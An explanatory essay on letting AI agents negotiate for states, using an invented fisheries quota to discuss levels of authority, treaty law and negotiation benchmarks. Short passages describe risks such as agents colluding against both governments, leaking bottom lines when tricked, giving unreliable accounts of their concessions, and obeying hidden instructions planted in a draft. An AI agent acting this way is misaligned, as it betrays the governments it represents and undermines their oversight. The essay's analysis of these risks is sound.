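# Delegating diplomatic negotiation to AI agents acting for states

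## What it means for a state to let an AI agent negotiate

States settle fishing quotas, tariffs, borders and ceasefires by negotiation. Representatives of each government exchange proposals until they have a text both governments can accept, or until they give up. A government could hand part of that job to an AI agent, a language-model system that negotiates over many turns and has some freedom to choose its offers. Its counterpart in the talks might be a human diplomat or another state's AI agent.

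Diplomacy already relies on delegation. A president seldom negotiates fishing rights in person; the government sends negotiators with instructions. Bargaining theorists call the party a negotiator acts for the "principal". A private company's principal is usually easy to identify, but a state usually has several (a leader, a ministry, a parliament), and they may disagree. An agent that serves the ministry faithfully can still negotiate a deal that parliament rejects.

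### From preparation to ratification

An invented example will illustrate the stages from here on. States A and B fish the same stock, and their governments have to divide the year's total catch of 100 thousand tonnes. A's share is x thousand tonnes, and B's is 100 − x.

To prepare, officials at A's fisheries ministry collect catch records, reread what B said and signed in earlier years, ask the fishing ports what terms they would accept, and try to guess what B would accept. The ministry then writes a mandate, which is the set of goals, limits and instructions that a principal gives its negotiator. A's mandate might set a target of 60 and a floor of 45, and require the negotiator to call the capital before trading fish for some other term. Mandates vary widely in how much discretion they give the negotiator, from reading out prepared positions to settling terms on the spot.

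A's delegation then asks for 65, B's delegation proposes 40, and they move closer over days or months. Most offers at this stage are not binding. Negotiators commonly treat every concession as provisional until they have settled the whole package, so A can offer 55 on Tuesday and withdraw it on Thursday if B refuses to compromise on something else.

Drafting overlaps with making offers, because wording carries concessions too. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who covers AI governance, explains in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that "took note of" is neutral in diplomatic usage, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. In a fisheries treaty, the choice between "shall" and "should" can determine whether inspectors ever board a boat. Negotiators also talk with their own side throughout. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, counts these talks among the tracks of any diplomatic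 negotiation, and they are part of why he considers negotiation the most complex diplomatic function.

When the text is final, representatives sign it, often under full powers, a document naming who may represent the state in making a treaty. Many treaties take effect only after ratification, which is formal or informal approval at home. In A, that means a vote in parliament. If parliament votes no, A has failed to keep a bargain that its delegation may have made in good faith. The political scientist Robert Putnam, who described diplomacy as a game played at two tables, one abroad and one at home, called this involuntary defection.

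### What each side could accept

A side's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no deal. A's ministry would accept 40, but A's parliament would accept nothing below 45. B's government and parliament would both accept any x up to 60, which leaves B at least 40 thousand tonnes.

A deal at 42 would satisfy A's ministry and delight B, but A's parliament would reject it. A's floor is therefore 45 for any deal that parliament must ratify. A state's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win ratification at home. A's win-set runs from 45 upwards and B's from 60 downwards, so they overlap between 45 and 60. That overlap is the zone of agreement, the set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. If A's parliament had insisted on 61, there would be no zone, and even the most skilled negotiator could not produce a treaty that both states would ratify.

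Inside the zone both states gain from any deal, and they bargain over how to divide the 15 thousand tonnes between the two limits. An even split gives x = 52.5, where each state does 7.5 thousand tonnes better than its limit. John Nash's solution, the standard benchmark in bargaining theory, picks the x that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that product is (x − 45)(60 − x), which also peaks at 52.5, provided each side values every extra tonne equally.

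Real negotiators don't have to reach that outcome. A delegation that can wait, or that knows more about the other side's limits, may do much better. The number is still a useful benchmark. If A's negotiator gets 47, the ministry can ask why the result fell 5.5 short.

Treaties rarely set just one number, so the example has two further terms. The first is observer coverage, the share of fishing trips that carry an independent observer. Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage is worth 1 thousand tonnes to A, so A could give up 2 thousand tonnes of fish for 20 more points and be no worse off. The second is a clause requiring the two governments to review the deal every year, which is worth 3 thousand tonnes to each state, whatever they decide about the fish. Before counting observers, a treaty at 52.5 is worth 55.5 to A and 50.5 to B with the clause, and 52.5 and 47.5 without it.

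### What makes a language model an agent

A language model produces text in reply to text. Pérez-Hernández writes that most diplomats paste a draft resolution into one, ask for a summary, close the tab, and do the same the next day. An agent, as the essay uses the term, takes the initiative. It can follow six committees at once, identify which delegations changed their language in the previous day's debate, and prepare a briefing before anyone asks.

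The difference lies mostly in the software around the model. Suppose B sends A an offer of 48 with 30 percent observer coverage. The software gives the model its mandate, the record of the talks so far and the new offer. The model may use tools, such as a calculator that converts the package into tonnes or a search of past treaties. It then chooses and writes a reply. The software either sends the reply to B or holds it for an official to read, and when B answers, the process repeats. The engineering is almost the same in both cases, but the state has delegated much more if no official reads the reply before it goes out.

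The word "agent" can mislead, because it covers both assistants and negotiators. Pérez-Hernández recommends agents that assist diplomats: a policy analyst, a meeting analyst, a drafter and a coordinator. They do the preparatory work so that diplomats can concentrate on judgment, relationships and the negotiation itself. An agent that makes the offers is a different proposal, even if it uses the same model.

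The case for delegating more to agents rests largely on capacity. Pérez-Hernández estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents can do work that used to take fifteen. This is one practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but the need is real for a small foreign ministry that can't staff every meeting. The ministries that need the help most may not get it, though. Guru (2025) warns in *The Future of Diplomacy* that customised negotiation tools are expensive and could leave diplomats from poorer countries at a disadvantage in important talks.

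### What governments do with AI today

As of late 2026, the public record shows governments using AI to prepare for talks, draft text and, to a lesser extent, simulate the other side.

Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, is one of the more senior officials to describe the practice. The Russian state-owned news agency Prime reported his remarks to journalists on November 27, 2026, in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* ("AI helps prepare for international negotiations, Dmitriev said"). Dmitriev said that a user can load data into a neural network, ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He also said that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical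 breakthrough", but that people must always check the output and that the human role is extremely important.

These are remarks to the press, and neither Prime nor APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), which quotes them at greater length, connects them to particular talks. APN, a Russian political news site, adds that it is not quite clear whether Dmitriev meant a domestic model, because he had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American model. The model's origin matters to a negotiator because anyone who asks a foreign company's model to improve a draft treaty has to tell it what the improvement should achieve.

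Dmitriev's second question also has a limit, as the fisheries case shows. A model can always redraft a text to favour A more, and if asked often enough, it will produce a well-argued treaty at x = 70 that B will never sign.

American diplomats use AI in similar ways, on a larger scale and less formally. Slunkin lists briefing books, studies of counterparts' biographies, drafts of bilateral agreements and stress tests of negotiating arguments among the daily uses. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write talking points for an OECD meeting in 2023 and found them close enough in quality to the department's own "to be scary". Kruchoski (2026), in *Leading from the Edge*, describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built ten usable tools, including custom chatbots for negotiation training. One officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions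 to a major speech, synthesise cables and draft strategic recommendations, and finished several days of work in an afternoon. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* puts the federal investment at $18.2 million.

Most of the effort to apply AI to negotiation goes into preparation, and multilateral talks show why. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a conference session held in India in February 2026. There, the former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos recalled negotiating that organisation's recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries, with 55,000 comments to process. She said that AI could have mapped where each country stood. At the same session, researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center presented a plan for tools covering research, analysis, strategy and execution. The tools they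 named for use during talks were services such as live transcription and translation, not tools that bargain. The panel agreed that human authority had to stay central.

Simulation comes closest to the exchange of offers. WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, have tested AI on possible agreements to end the war in Ukraine. According to Guru, they built their first simulator by training a language model on peace treaties and on news articles about each party's negotiating posture. A user enters preferences on territory, security, justice and economics, and the model drafts an agreement and scores how acceptable each element would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the European Union. These scores estimate where the zone of agreement discussed above lies.

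Pérez-Hernández, who proposes a similar "sandbox" in which agents imitate other delegations, cautions that the result only shows what delegations have consistently done before and is not a prediction. A harder problem is that negotiators misstate their limits on purpose. Charlie Posniak, one of the Belfer researchers at the February session, named deliberate misrepresentation as one of three technical challenges for AI in diplomacy. A model that has learned from B's speeches may well put B's limit at 50, because B's ministers keep saying they will never go higher, even though B's real limit, which no speech mentions, is 60.

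The models' low scores as advisers are another reason for caution. IFIT (2026), a peacebuilding institute, tests models on the advice they give about conflict resolution. ChatGPT received the year's highest score, 47 out of 100. Claude scored 42, and Mistral scored 30.2, the lowest of the six models. Five of the six had improved since the year before. The test measures advice and is weak evidence of bargaining skill, but IFIT also reports that local peacemakers increasingly rely on these models as frontline advisers.

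None of these accounts describes an AI agent that exchanged binding offers with another state on its government's behalf. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened in private, since press remarks and magazine articles would be unlikely to mention a secret trial. The closest example they give of an AI speaking for a state is probably Victoria Shi, the AI-generated spokesperson that Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced in 2024. According to Slunkin, it delivers official statements on consular matters, which involves no bargaining. Language models have bargained with one another elsewhere, for example in an MIT competition of thousands of automated negotiations that featured at a summit of Harvard's Program on Negotiation (2025), but no government was bound by the results.

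Slunkin expects negotiation to remain the hardest function to hand over entirely, because it requires reading emotions, recognising deceit and devising new solutions. Arguments of this kind depend on what models cannot yet do, and they have tended to weaken as models improve. Slunkin also expects that future models may learn to read faces and detect deceit from video. Pérez-Hernández gives a reason that would still apply with better models: diplomats put their names on the cables they send, and institutions have to state who is responsible when an AI-assisted analysis proves wrong. The essay's practical advice is to start with low-stakes pilots designed to fail safely. Negotiating a yearly fishing quota between friendly neighbours would be a reasonable candidate.

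### Four difficulties

Even that pilot would have four problems. The first is credibility. If A's agent announces that it will walk away from anything below 50, B has little reason to believe it, because A's ministry can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute. The second is leakage, where an agent reveals its principal's private information to the counterpart through its words or its pattern of offers. MIT Sloan's *AI meets negotiation* warns that people can trick some negotiating bots into revealing their final offers early, which here would tell B that A would accept 45. The third is collusion, where the two agents coordinate in a way that leaves both governments worse off than another available deal would. For example, the agents might drop the review clause to close the talks sooner, and each state would lose 3 thousand tonnes. The fourth is audit. Before A approves the treaty,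 somebody has to work out from a long record what the agent conceded, what it got in return and whether it had to concede at all, and the agent's own explanation may not be reliable.

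## How much authority to give the agent, and whether its word binds the state

Before A's fisheries ministry picks a model or writes a mandate, it has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Each extra power saves work but makes some mistakes permanent, and B may argue that A is legally bound by whatever the agent wrote.

*Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay on AI in great-power diplomacy, adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars to measure how much of a state's entire diplomacy is automated. The scale runs from a co-pilot that drafts letters on request to a system that can declare war. For a single negotiation, it is more useful to ask when an official must give approval. That gives four levels: the agent advises a diplomat, drafts text, exchanges offers subject to approval, or concludes terms alone.

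### Four levels of authority

An agent that only advises gives A analysis and a longer institutional memory. Pérez-Hernández points out that diplomats change posts every three or four years and usually take their knowledge with them. A newcomer could ask an agent what A's position was on the last draft. Very little at this level is irreversible, because the diplomat can ignore bad advice, but A can't take back information its officials typed in if an outside company stores it.

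Drafting saves more time, and models can attempt whole treaties. *Large Language Models and International Law* tests them on texts ranging from a US-China extradition treaty to a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. A diplomat still decides what to send, but B will still have the draft if A later withdraws it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how states make and leave treaties. Under Article 32, lawyers who find a treaty ambiguous may consult its preparatory work, which can include earlier drafts. If A's agent wrote that inspectors "shall" board boats and the final text has "should", B can later cite the change as proof that boarding is optional.

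When the agent exchanges offers subject to approval, an official might approve every message or only the final package. A can negotiate faster and explore many more packages, and it formally gives up nothing until the official approves. But if the agent offers 48 on Monday and the ministry withdraws the offer on Tuesday, B's delegation has still seen it and will be reluctant to settle at 55.

An agent that can conclude terms alone can close a deal while the state's officials are asleep, and the state can't simply undo the obligation. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The state must also give at least twelve months' notice, so a one-year fishing quota would expire before the notice period ended.

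### Choosing a level

How much authority the agent gets should depend most on how easily the result can be reversed. A bad quota hurts A for one season, and the ministry can try to negotiate a better one the next year. But a bad border may last for generations, partly because Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't let a state use a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving a boundary treaty.

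An agent is more useful when a negotiation covers many issues, provided that A can measure what it wants. Ten terms with five options each make almost ten million packages, too many for a delegation to compare by hand. A model can search them, but only if A has specified what each term is worth. Tonnes of fish and percentages of observer coverage are easy to score, but an apology for a sunken trawler is not. If the agent scores the apology at zero, it will give it up in exchange for half a tonne of fish.

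Urgency is a reason both to give an agent more authority and to limit it. Two navies trying to avoid a clash at sea may have only minutes, so an agent that answers at once is useful, but nobody would have time to notice if its answer was wrong. A state could let its agent act alone only on a few steps that officials have approved in advance, such as a mutual withdrawal of ten nautical miles.

Other deals depend on personal trust. A ceasefire may hold because one commander believes another's assurance that he can restrain a militia, and very little of that trust appears in the text. A would be wise to limit the agent to advice and drafting in such cases. The yearly quota between friendly neighbours does much better on all of these criteria, so it is reasonable to let an agent exchange offers over it. These are judgements, since there is no public record of states delegating at the higher levels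 to check them against.

### What wider delegation could gain

Talks take money and staff time, so governments skip negotiations that aren't worth the effort. Suppose A and B have settled a quota and only the review clause, worth 3 thousand tonnes to each of them, is missing. If another round of talks would take money and staff time worth 4 thousand tonnes to each government, neither will propose one. If agents reduce that to 1 thousand tonnes, both states gain from talking. States probably miss many small deals like this, on port fees or scientific data, because their officials don't have time to negotiate them.

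Very small delegations have the most to gain. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a Geneva master's thesis that draws on interviews with diplomats, counts a permanent mission to the UN in Geneva as small if it has five diplomats or fewer. The Central African Republic's mission has four. A mission of that size can't read every document or attend parallel sessions, and it can't rotate its people through a long night of talks as a large one can. It often has to join a regional bloc to be heard, and then defends interests that aren't always its own.

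Better advice relieves only part of this, because four diplomats with limited attention still have to read the advice and go to the meetings. If an agent could bargain over the routine paragraphs in three committees and bring back texts for approval, those four could spend the day on the paragraph that matters to their government. This is probably the best argument for letting agents do more than advise, provided that small states can afford good tools. Foloppe adds that they would need training and data protection.

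### Why people should stay at the table

Much of the case for human negotiators concerns judgement. Pérez-Hernández argues that an agent can report what every delegation said, but not what it meant or left unsaid. Better models may narrow that gap, but they do less to address the essay's other point, that people build trust over years of talking in hallways and over dinners. B's minister may accept a promise because the person who made it would be ashamed to break it or will need a favour later, and neither reason applies to an agent.

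Adding a human supervisor may also make the results worse. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a newsletter essay on American diplomacy, cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the best people or models working alone. The teams were especially poor at making decisions but good at creating content. The essay treats this as a reason for caution about AI, but where the model is the better negotiator, the finding could equally support leaving the person out. The essay also argues, more worryingly for a ministry, that people who use AI well can already do the task themselves, so they notice when the output is wrong. If A stops training negotiators, it will eventually have nobody who can judge the agreements its agent negotiates.

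A state can delegate the work of negotiating more easily than responsibility for the result. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) warns that when AI agents deliberate without people, humans lose agency in shaping their own society. A minister who merely approved a finished fisheries treaty, for example, may not know which alternatives the delegations rejected and why, and so may be less able to defend it to the fishing ports than one who took part in the talks.

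Under these arguments, an agent could have broad authority to exchange offers but very little to conclude terms. Nearly all the time it saves comes before the signature, since a human can sign in a minute.

### An experiment with advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared different degrees of delegation in a bargaining game. They recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three over three games, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each player had private values for the colours and earned a larger bonus the more they gained. On each turn one player proposed a swap, and the other two privately accepted or declined it.

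In one game, players could ask an AI adviser to recommend a move, which they could change. In another, an AI coach commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third, an AI delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, the order of the games was random, and on every turn players could choose to act without AI. Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the share of the largest possible total gain it achieved. In an earlier study, groups without AI had scored 0.537.

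| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would prefer it in a future game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Share of offers made with AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Change in group score compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

Players preferred the adviser, but groups did best with the delegate. The evidence for this gain of 0.084 is weak. Its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the delegate had no effect, is 0.033. After the standard correction for testing three kinds of assistance, it rises to 0.10, above the customary threshold of 0.05. The groups without AI also played earlier, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

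Zhu and colleagues explain this by a "human filter". People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29.4 percent of the time, and more often shrank the trade than enlarged it. Only 30.5 percent revised an offer after hearing from the coach. When the coach disagreed with a decision to accept or decline, people nearly always kept their decision.

This fits only part of the data. Accepted offers that came from the adviser created nearly as much joint gain (3.20) as those from the delegate (3.29). The larger difference was in offers people made without AI, which created 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. The delegate's bolder trades may have encouraged everyone, or the people who chose to play by hand in those games may have been better traders, a possibility the experimenters raise. The delegate also had a time advantage, because the model used about ten seconds of each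 sixty-second turn and the adviser's users had to read and decide in the time left.

The result is suggestive at best for diplomacy. The players couldn't talk freely, had no continuing relationship, didn't know when others were using AI, and had no parliament to answer to. A diplomat might shrink an offer because B's minister would take the original as an insult, and a score like this one would record only the loss. Zhu and colleagues accept that such edits may protect relationships. Even so, A has some reason to check whether its officials' changes improve the agent's offers.

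The study also proposes a compromise, a "veto window", in which the agent's move waits in a queue and goes out unless the user stops it in time. That might work for provisional offers, but it would be a poor way to give final consent, because an official could commit the state by missing an email.

### Full powers belong to a person

Treaty law already leaves consent to people. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent the state. Under Article 7, someone who produces full powers represents a state in adopting or authenticating a treaty's text, or in consenting to the treaty. The document isn't needed if practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to dispense with it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need it either, and ambassadors don't need it to adopt the text of a treaty with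 the country where they serve.

The drafters in 1969 almost certainly weren't thinking of software. The ordinary meaning of "person" is against including an agent, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as one if both states choose to treat it as a representative. It is safer to assume that A can't give its agent full powers. But Article 7 covers only adopting, authenticating and consenting to a treaty, and has no rule on who may exchange offers beforehand. A's agent could therefore bargain for months, as long as people with authority adopt the text and sign it.

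The agent might still tell B "we accept". Under Article 8, an act by a person without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and an agent that isn't a person can hardly have more power to bind the state. But Article 8 doesn't say what form the confirmation must take, so if the ministry began issuing fishing licences on the agent's terms, B could argue that A had confirmed the acceptance.

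Depending on the treaty, the human signature may bind A at once (Article 12) or leave A unbound until ratification (Article 14). Before ratification, Article 18 still obliges A not to defeat the object and purpose of what it has signed, until it makes clear that it won't join. For example, A couldn't sign a fish conservation treaty and then let its fleet deplete the stock while parliament debates. An official with doubts about the agent's work can sign *ad referendum*, which counts as a full signature only once A confirms it.

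A's private instructions give it little protection. Suppose A's delegate holds full powers and a confidential order not to go below 45, but relies on the agent's arithmetic and signs at 43. The treaty binds on signature. Under Article 47, A can invoke the order only if it notified B of the restriction before the delegate consented, and telling B about the 45 would reveal A's bottom line. A can instead notify B that no message from the agent expresses consent and that only the fisheries minister may sign, which reveals nothing about what A would accept.

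A state can use its domestic rules to escape a treaty only in extreme cases. Under Article 46, a breach of a state's own law on who may conclude treaties invalidates its consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. Breaching an internal ministry rule that someone must check every draft the agent writes would almost certainly fail that test. How Article 46 relates to Article 7 is unsettled, and *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists this among several basic questions that remain unanswered.

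### A mistaken, deceived or hacked agent

Now suppose that a minister has signed, and A discovers that something went wrong with the agent.

If the agent made a mistake, A would turn to Article 48, which lets a state invoke an error about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist and that formed an essential basis of its consent. An agent that misread a survey and reported a collapsed fish stock as healthy might have made such an error. A bad valuation would not qualify, because it is only a bad bargain. For example, if the agent treated 10 points of observer coverage as worth 10 thousand tonnes of fish when they are worth only 1 thousand, and gave up 8 thousand tonnes to get them, A would be 7 thousand tonnes worse off and could not rely on Article 48.

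Even the factual error might not help A, because a state cannot invoke an error if its own conduct contributed to it or if circumstances put the state on notice of a possible error. B would argue that A chose the model, knew that such models make mistakes and signed without checking. If an error affects only the wording, the treaty remains valid and the parties correct the text.

Deception fits the existing rules better. Article 49 applies when another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct has induced a state to conclude a treaty, whether the deceived negotiator was a diplomat or a machine. If B feeds forged catch records to A's agent and A signs because of them, A has a good case. Hidden instructions that B plants in a draft to steer A's model would plausibly count too, but an ordinary bluff about B's limit would hardly count. A would have to prove that the fraud led to its consent, which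 is harder if an official had the correct figures when approving the package.

Articles 50 and 51 cover corruption and coercion of a state's representative. Both assume a person who can be bribed or threatened, so they protect A's minister but not its software. If B pays a contractor to rewrite the agent's instructions, the contractor probably isn't A's representative either, and fraud is again the more promising ground.

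The most serious gap is that Articles 49 and 50 don't help if criminals or a third state break into the agent and change its offers, because both articles require misconduct by another negotiating state. State A, whose agent was hacked, would have to claim error instead, and state B would answer that A's weak security contributed to the error.

States rarely claim that a treaty is invalid, and the procedure is slow. Under Article 65, A must notify B of its claim and reasons, then normally wait at least three months for objections. If B objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If A keeps applying the treaty after it learns the facts, it may lose the right to complain about error, fraud or corruption. If its claim succeeds, A can demand a return to the earlier position as far as possible, but this can't restore fish that have already been caught.

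### Promises outside a treaty

A state can also bind itself without a signed text. In July 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish plans for sovereignty over all of Greenland. Norway proclaimed an occupation in eastern Greenland in 1931, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in 1933, by twelve votes to two. In the judgment, which Justia reproduces, the court called Ihlen's promise "unconditional and definitive" and held that it obliged Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty. Casebriefs' *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland (Norway v. Denmark)*, a student summary, reduces the case to the rule that a foreign minister's reply on a country's behalf binds the country.

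In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, decided in 1974, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers publicly announced that France would stop atmospheric testing after the 1974 series. The court held that these announcements bound France because France had intended to bind itself, even though no state had formally accepted them or given anything in return. It added that judges should interpret such statements restrictively.

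Both cases depended on the words of senior officials. An AI agent holds no office, so if it writes that A will never fish north of a certain line, that sentence alone shouldn't bind A under either ruling. But if the minister repeats the sentence at a press conference, or the ministry sends the agent's messages from the minister's account without a label, B could argue, with some justification, that it relied on the minister's word. A could remove most of this risk by labelling every message as a proposal that has no legal effect until a named official confirms it in writing.

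### Commercial law starts from the opposite rule

The rule is nearly the reverse for companies that use automated negotiators. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts rather than treaties and which legislatures can enact as national law. Under Article 5, a contract doesn't lose its validity merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action to whoever used it for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure, and an unexpected result doesn't change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the law describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and starts from the principle that a business using one bears the risk of its output.

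An optional Article 8 softens that principle. Suppose A and B are companies, A has been asking for 55, and a fault makes its agent offer 15. B can't rely on the offer, because A couldn't reasonably have expected it and B should have known that. If the agent offers 46 instead, B has no reason to suspect a fault, and A probably has to honour the offer. If A and B were states, neither offer would have any legal effect until A confirmed it. Article 8 has one advantage over the Vienna Convention in that it also covers outputs that third parties have tampered with, so a company whose agent is hacked has a defence if the other side should have noticed.

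Governments could adapt a commercial practice and still require human signatures. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* provides for a framework agreement, a set of rules that two businesses accept before their systems start making deals. A and B could do the same by treaty. Their ministers would sign the framework and their parliaments would ratify it once. Each autumn the agents would propose a new quota within 5,000 tonnes of the previous year's. It would apply only if a named official on each side confirmed it; otherwise the old quota would continue. The legal force would come from a text that people had signed. Even if A's official approved a bad number without reading it, A would lose at most 5,000 tonnes of quota that season.

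## Choosing the model and testing it before talks begin

Suppose A's ministry has decided to let an agent exchange offers over the yearly quota while officials approve the result. It now needs to choose a model. The ministry can learn very little from how often each candidate reaches a deal in a trial, although that is the easiest thing to count.

Three agents might each negotiate for A in 100 practice talks, with the limits used so far, 45 for A and 60 for B. The first accepts B's first offer of 46 every time, so it has a perfect agreement rate and gains 1 thousand tonnes over A's floor in each negotiation. The second holds out for 54, which it gets 80 times, and reaches no deal the other 20 times. It gains 9 thousand tonnes over the floor when it succeeds, or 7.2 thousand on average across all 100 talks. The third agrees to 43 every time, so it also has a perfect agreement rate, but A's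 parliament rejects every treaty.

### Four things to measure

The ministry should first measure surplus won, which is the agent's gain above A's floor as a share of the width of the zone of agreement. A failure to agree counts as zero. The agent that takes 46 wins 1/15 of the surplus, about 7 percent. The agent that holds out reaches agreement 80 percent of the time and wins 60 percent of the surplus when it does, so its score is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent.

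The ministry should report missed good deals separately, because it may not want an agent that fails one time in five even if it does well on average. To count bad deals accepted, the ministry also needs practice talks in which no deal fits within both sides' limits, since talks with room for a deal will rarely expose an agent that can't refuse one. If B's practice limit is 44, for example, the right result is no treaty, because any agreement would break at least one side's limit.

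The last measure is the deal's value once it is carried out. A quota of 55 is worth less than it looks if A's ports can only process 50.

### Nearly every deal closed, on very different terms

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that reports the first three measures separately. Each model bargains over a single price, as buyer or seller, with a simulated counterpart. Formulas determine the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency, toughness and offers, and a language model only puts the offers into words. Since the experimenters know the hidden limit, they can calculate what the tested model could have won. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no possible deal. The results below include a simple rule for comparison.

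| | Deals closed when one was possible | Share of surplus won | Negotiations with a serious rule breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.00% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 1.33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.640 | 0.06% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.00% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.06% |
| Rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.00% |
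| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.00% |

Doubao closed more deals than any other model but won far less than Claude Opus 4.6. On A's 15,000-tonne zone, the difference would be about 2,600 tonnes a year, though nobody has shown that the gap would be the same size in a fisheries negotiation.

When no deal could satisfy both sides' limits, only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever agreed to one, and it did so in 0.17 percent of those talks. But GLM-5.1, which came second on surplus, sometimes made offers beyond its own limit in such talks. These offers led to no bad deals because the simulated counterpart's limit required even more. A ministry should still count them as failures, since a counterpart with a less demanding limit would have accepted them.

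All 13 models won less when the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they gave few, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly. If that is right, B's diplomats could gain some advantage over A's agent just by choosing their tone.

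In the other result, Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1 percent of its gap to the best possible strategy when the experimenters gave it the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit and character, but it closed the whole gap when they told it the true values. A's analysts will usually have probabilities to offer ("B's limit is likely to be between 55 and 62"), so the ministry should check whether having them improves its agent's negotiating.

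Bad deals were much more common in a study that included older models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, the seller didn't, and the two bargained over quantity and payment. Liang and Xu compared the results with the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, given what it infers from the other's offers.

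When each model negotiated against itself, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain. All agents had instructions to reject contracts that lost money for one side, but the weakest tier, one older model from each company, accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent and the top tier in none.

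Liang and Xu conclude that weak models need an automatic profit check. For A, this would be a short program, separate from the model, that calculates what each package is worth and blocks any below A's floor. It would cost very little, so A should probably use it with a strong model too.

The agents also negotiated for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium play. Each extra round reduced the value of the deal in the game, but a round between machines takes seconds, so the delay matters less to a ministry with months to negotiate.

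A ranking of general ability would not have predicted which side got the better terms. In games between copies of the same model, buyers received on average 40 percent of the gain from the deal with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model got only 27 percent as the seller against another company's best model. A state doesn't choose its counterpart's model, so it should test each candidate in the role it will play, against models from several suppliers.

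Patience mattered more than any of this. The experimenters told both agents how much each side lost by waiting, and those numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design produced. A ministry could easily blame a model for a result caused by a badly chosen instruction.

### The losers may not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that officials watching a trial would recognise a poor negotiator. In December 2025 the company let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings and haggled for a week, and no human approved the deals. Four copies of the market ran in parallel, but employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one. In that copy, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus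 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Among items that sold at least twice across the four copies, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The mean price in the market was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

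People barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred the deals Haiku made. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

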